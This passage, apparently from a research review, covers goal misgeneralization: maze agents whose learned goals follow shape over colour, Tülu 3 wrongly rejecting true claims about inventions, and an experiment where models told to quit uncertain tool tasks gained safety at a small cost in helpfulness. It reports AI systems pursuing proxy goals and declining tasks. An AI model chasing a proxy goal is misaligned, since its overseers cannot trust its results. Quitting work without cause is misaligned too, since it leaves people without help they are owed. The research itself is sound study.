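Researchers could also try to predict from an agent's training which goal it will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents on another object. They put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first, over 100 trials for each of 276 pairs.

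The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score for each object using three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with the yellow gem. Which of two matched features becomes the goal therefore seems to depend on details such as the particular shapes, colours and network.

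Earlier goals also persisted through later training. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the second object's other feature less than it otherwise would have. An established cue can thus keep the agent from learning a new one, much as a classifier gives most of the weight to the stronger of two matched cues. Brown and Young also built a model that represents an agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how each stage of training changes them. It predicted the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to.

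Few of the tests involve new combinations in the strict sense. Training an agent on red crosses and then black rings covers two colours and two shapes, which combine into four objects. Only 6 of the 276 pairs consist entirely of these objects, and every other pair includes a colour or shape that was never part of a training goal. The results therefore mainly show how goals extend to new colours and shapes. A direct test of new combinations would have the agent choose between, for example, a red ring and a black cross.

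### Language-model agents

There is little direct evidence of goal misgeneralization in language models. Plaut, writing in early 2026, knew of demonstrations only in video games and of no systematic study in large language models. One difficulty is that outsiders seldom know what the training text contained, which is also a problem for tests of new combinations.

Tülu 3 tends to reject true claims about inventions, which Murray and colleagues traced to a dataset of false-premise questions. This behavior is close to goal misgeneralization, because the dataset was consistent with both "reject claims in this form" and "reject false claims", just as the CoinRun levels were consistent with both "move right" and "get the coin". But a single wrong answer doesn't show that a model is pursuing a goal. An agent that takes many steps, adapts to obstacles, and still works towards the wrong result would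 be stronger evidence.

Some evidence suggests that language models can register their own uncertainty. Plaut summarizes an experiment with 15 models in which the highest probability a model gave to any answer on a multiple-choice question helped predict whether its answer was correct, and did so better for more capable models. In another experiment, 12 models carried out 144 simulated tasks with software tools. Telling the models to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment didn't include a prompt that asked for caution without mentioning quitting, so the improvement may not have come from the option to quit.

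Neither experiment separated an intended goal from a proxy. A model that can recognise a risky task or a doubtful answer may still show no uncertainty when it pursues the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin.
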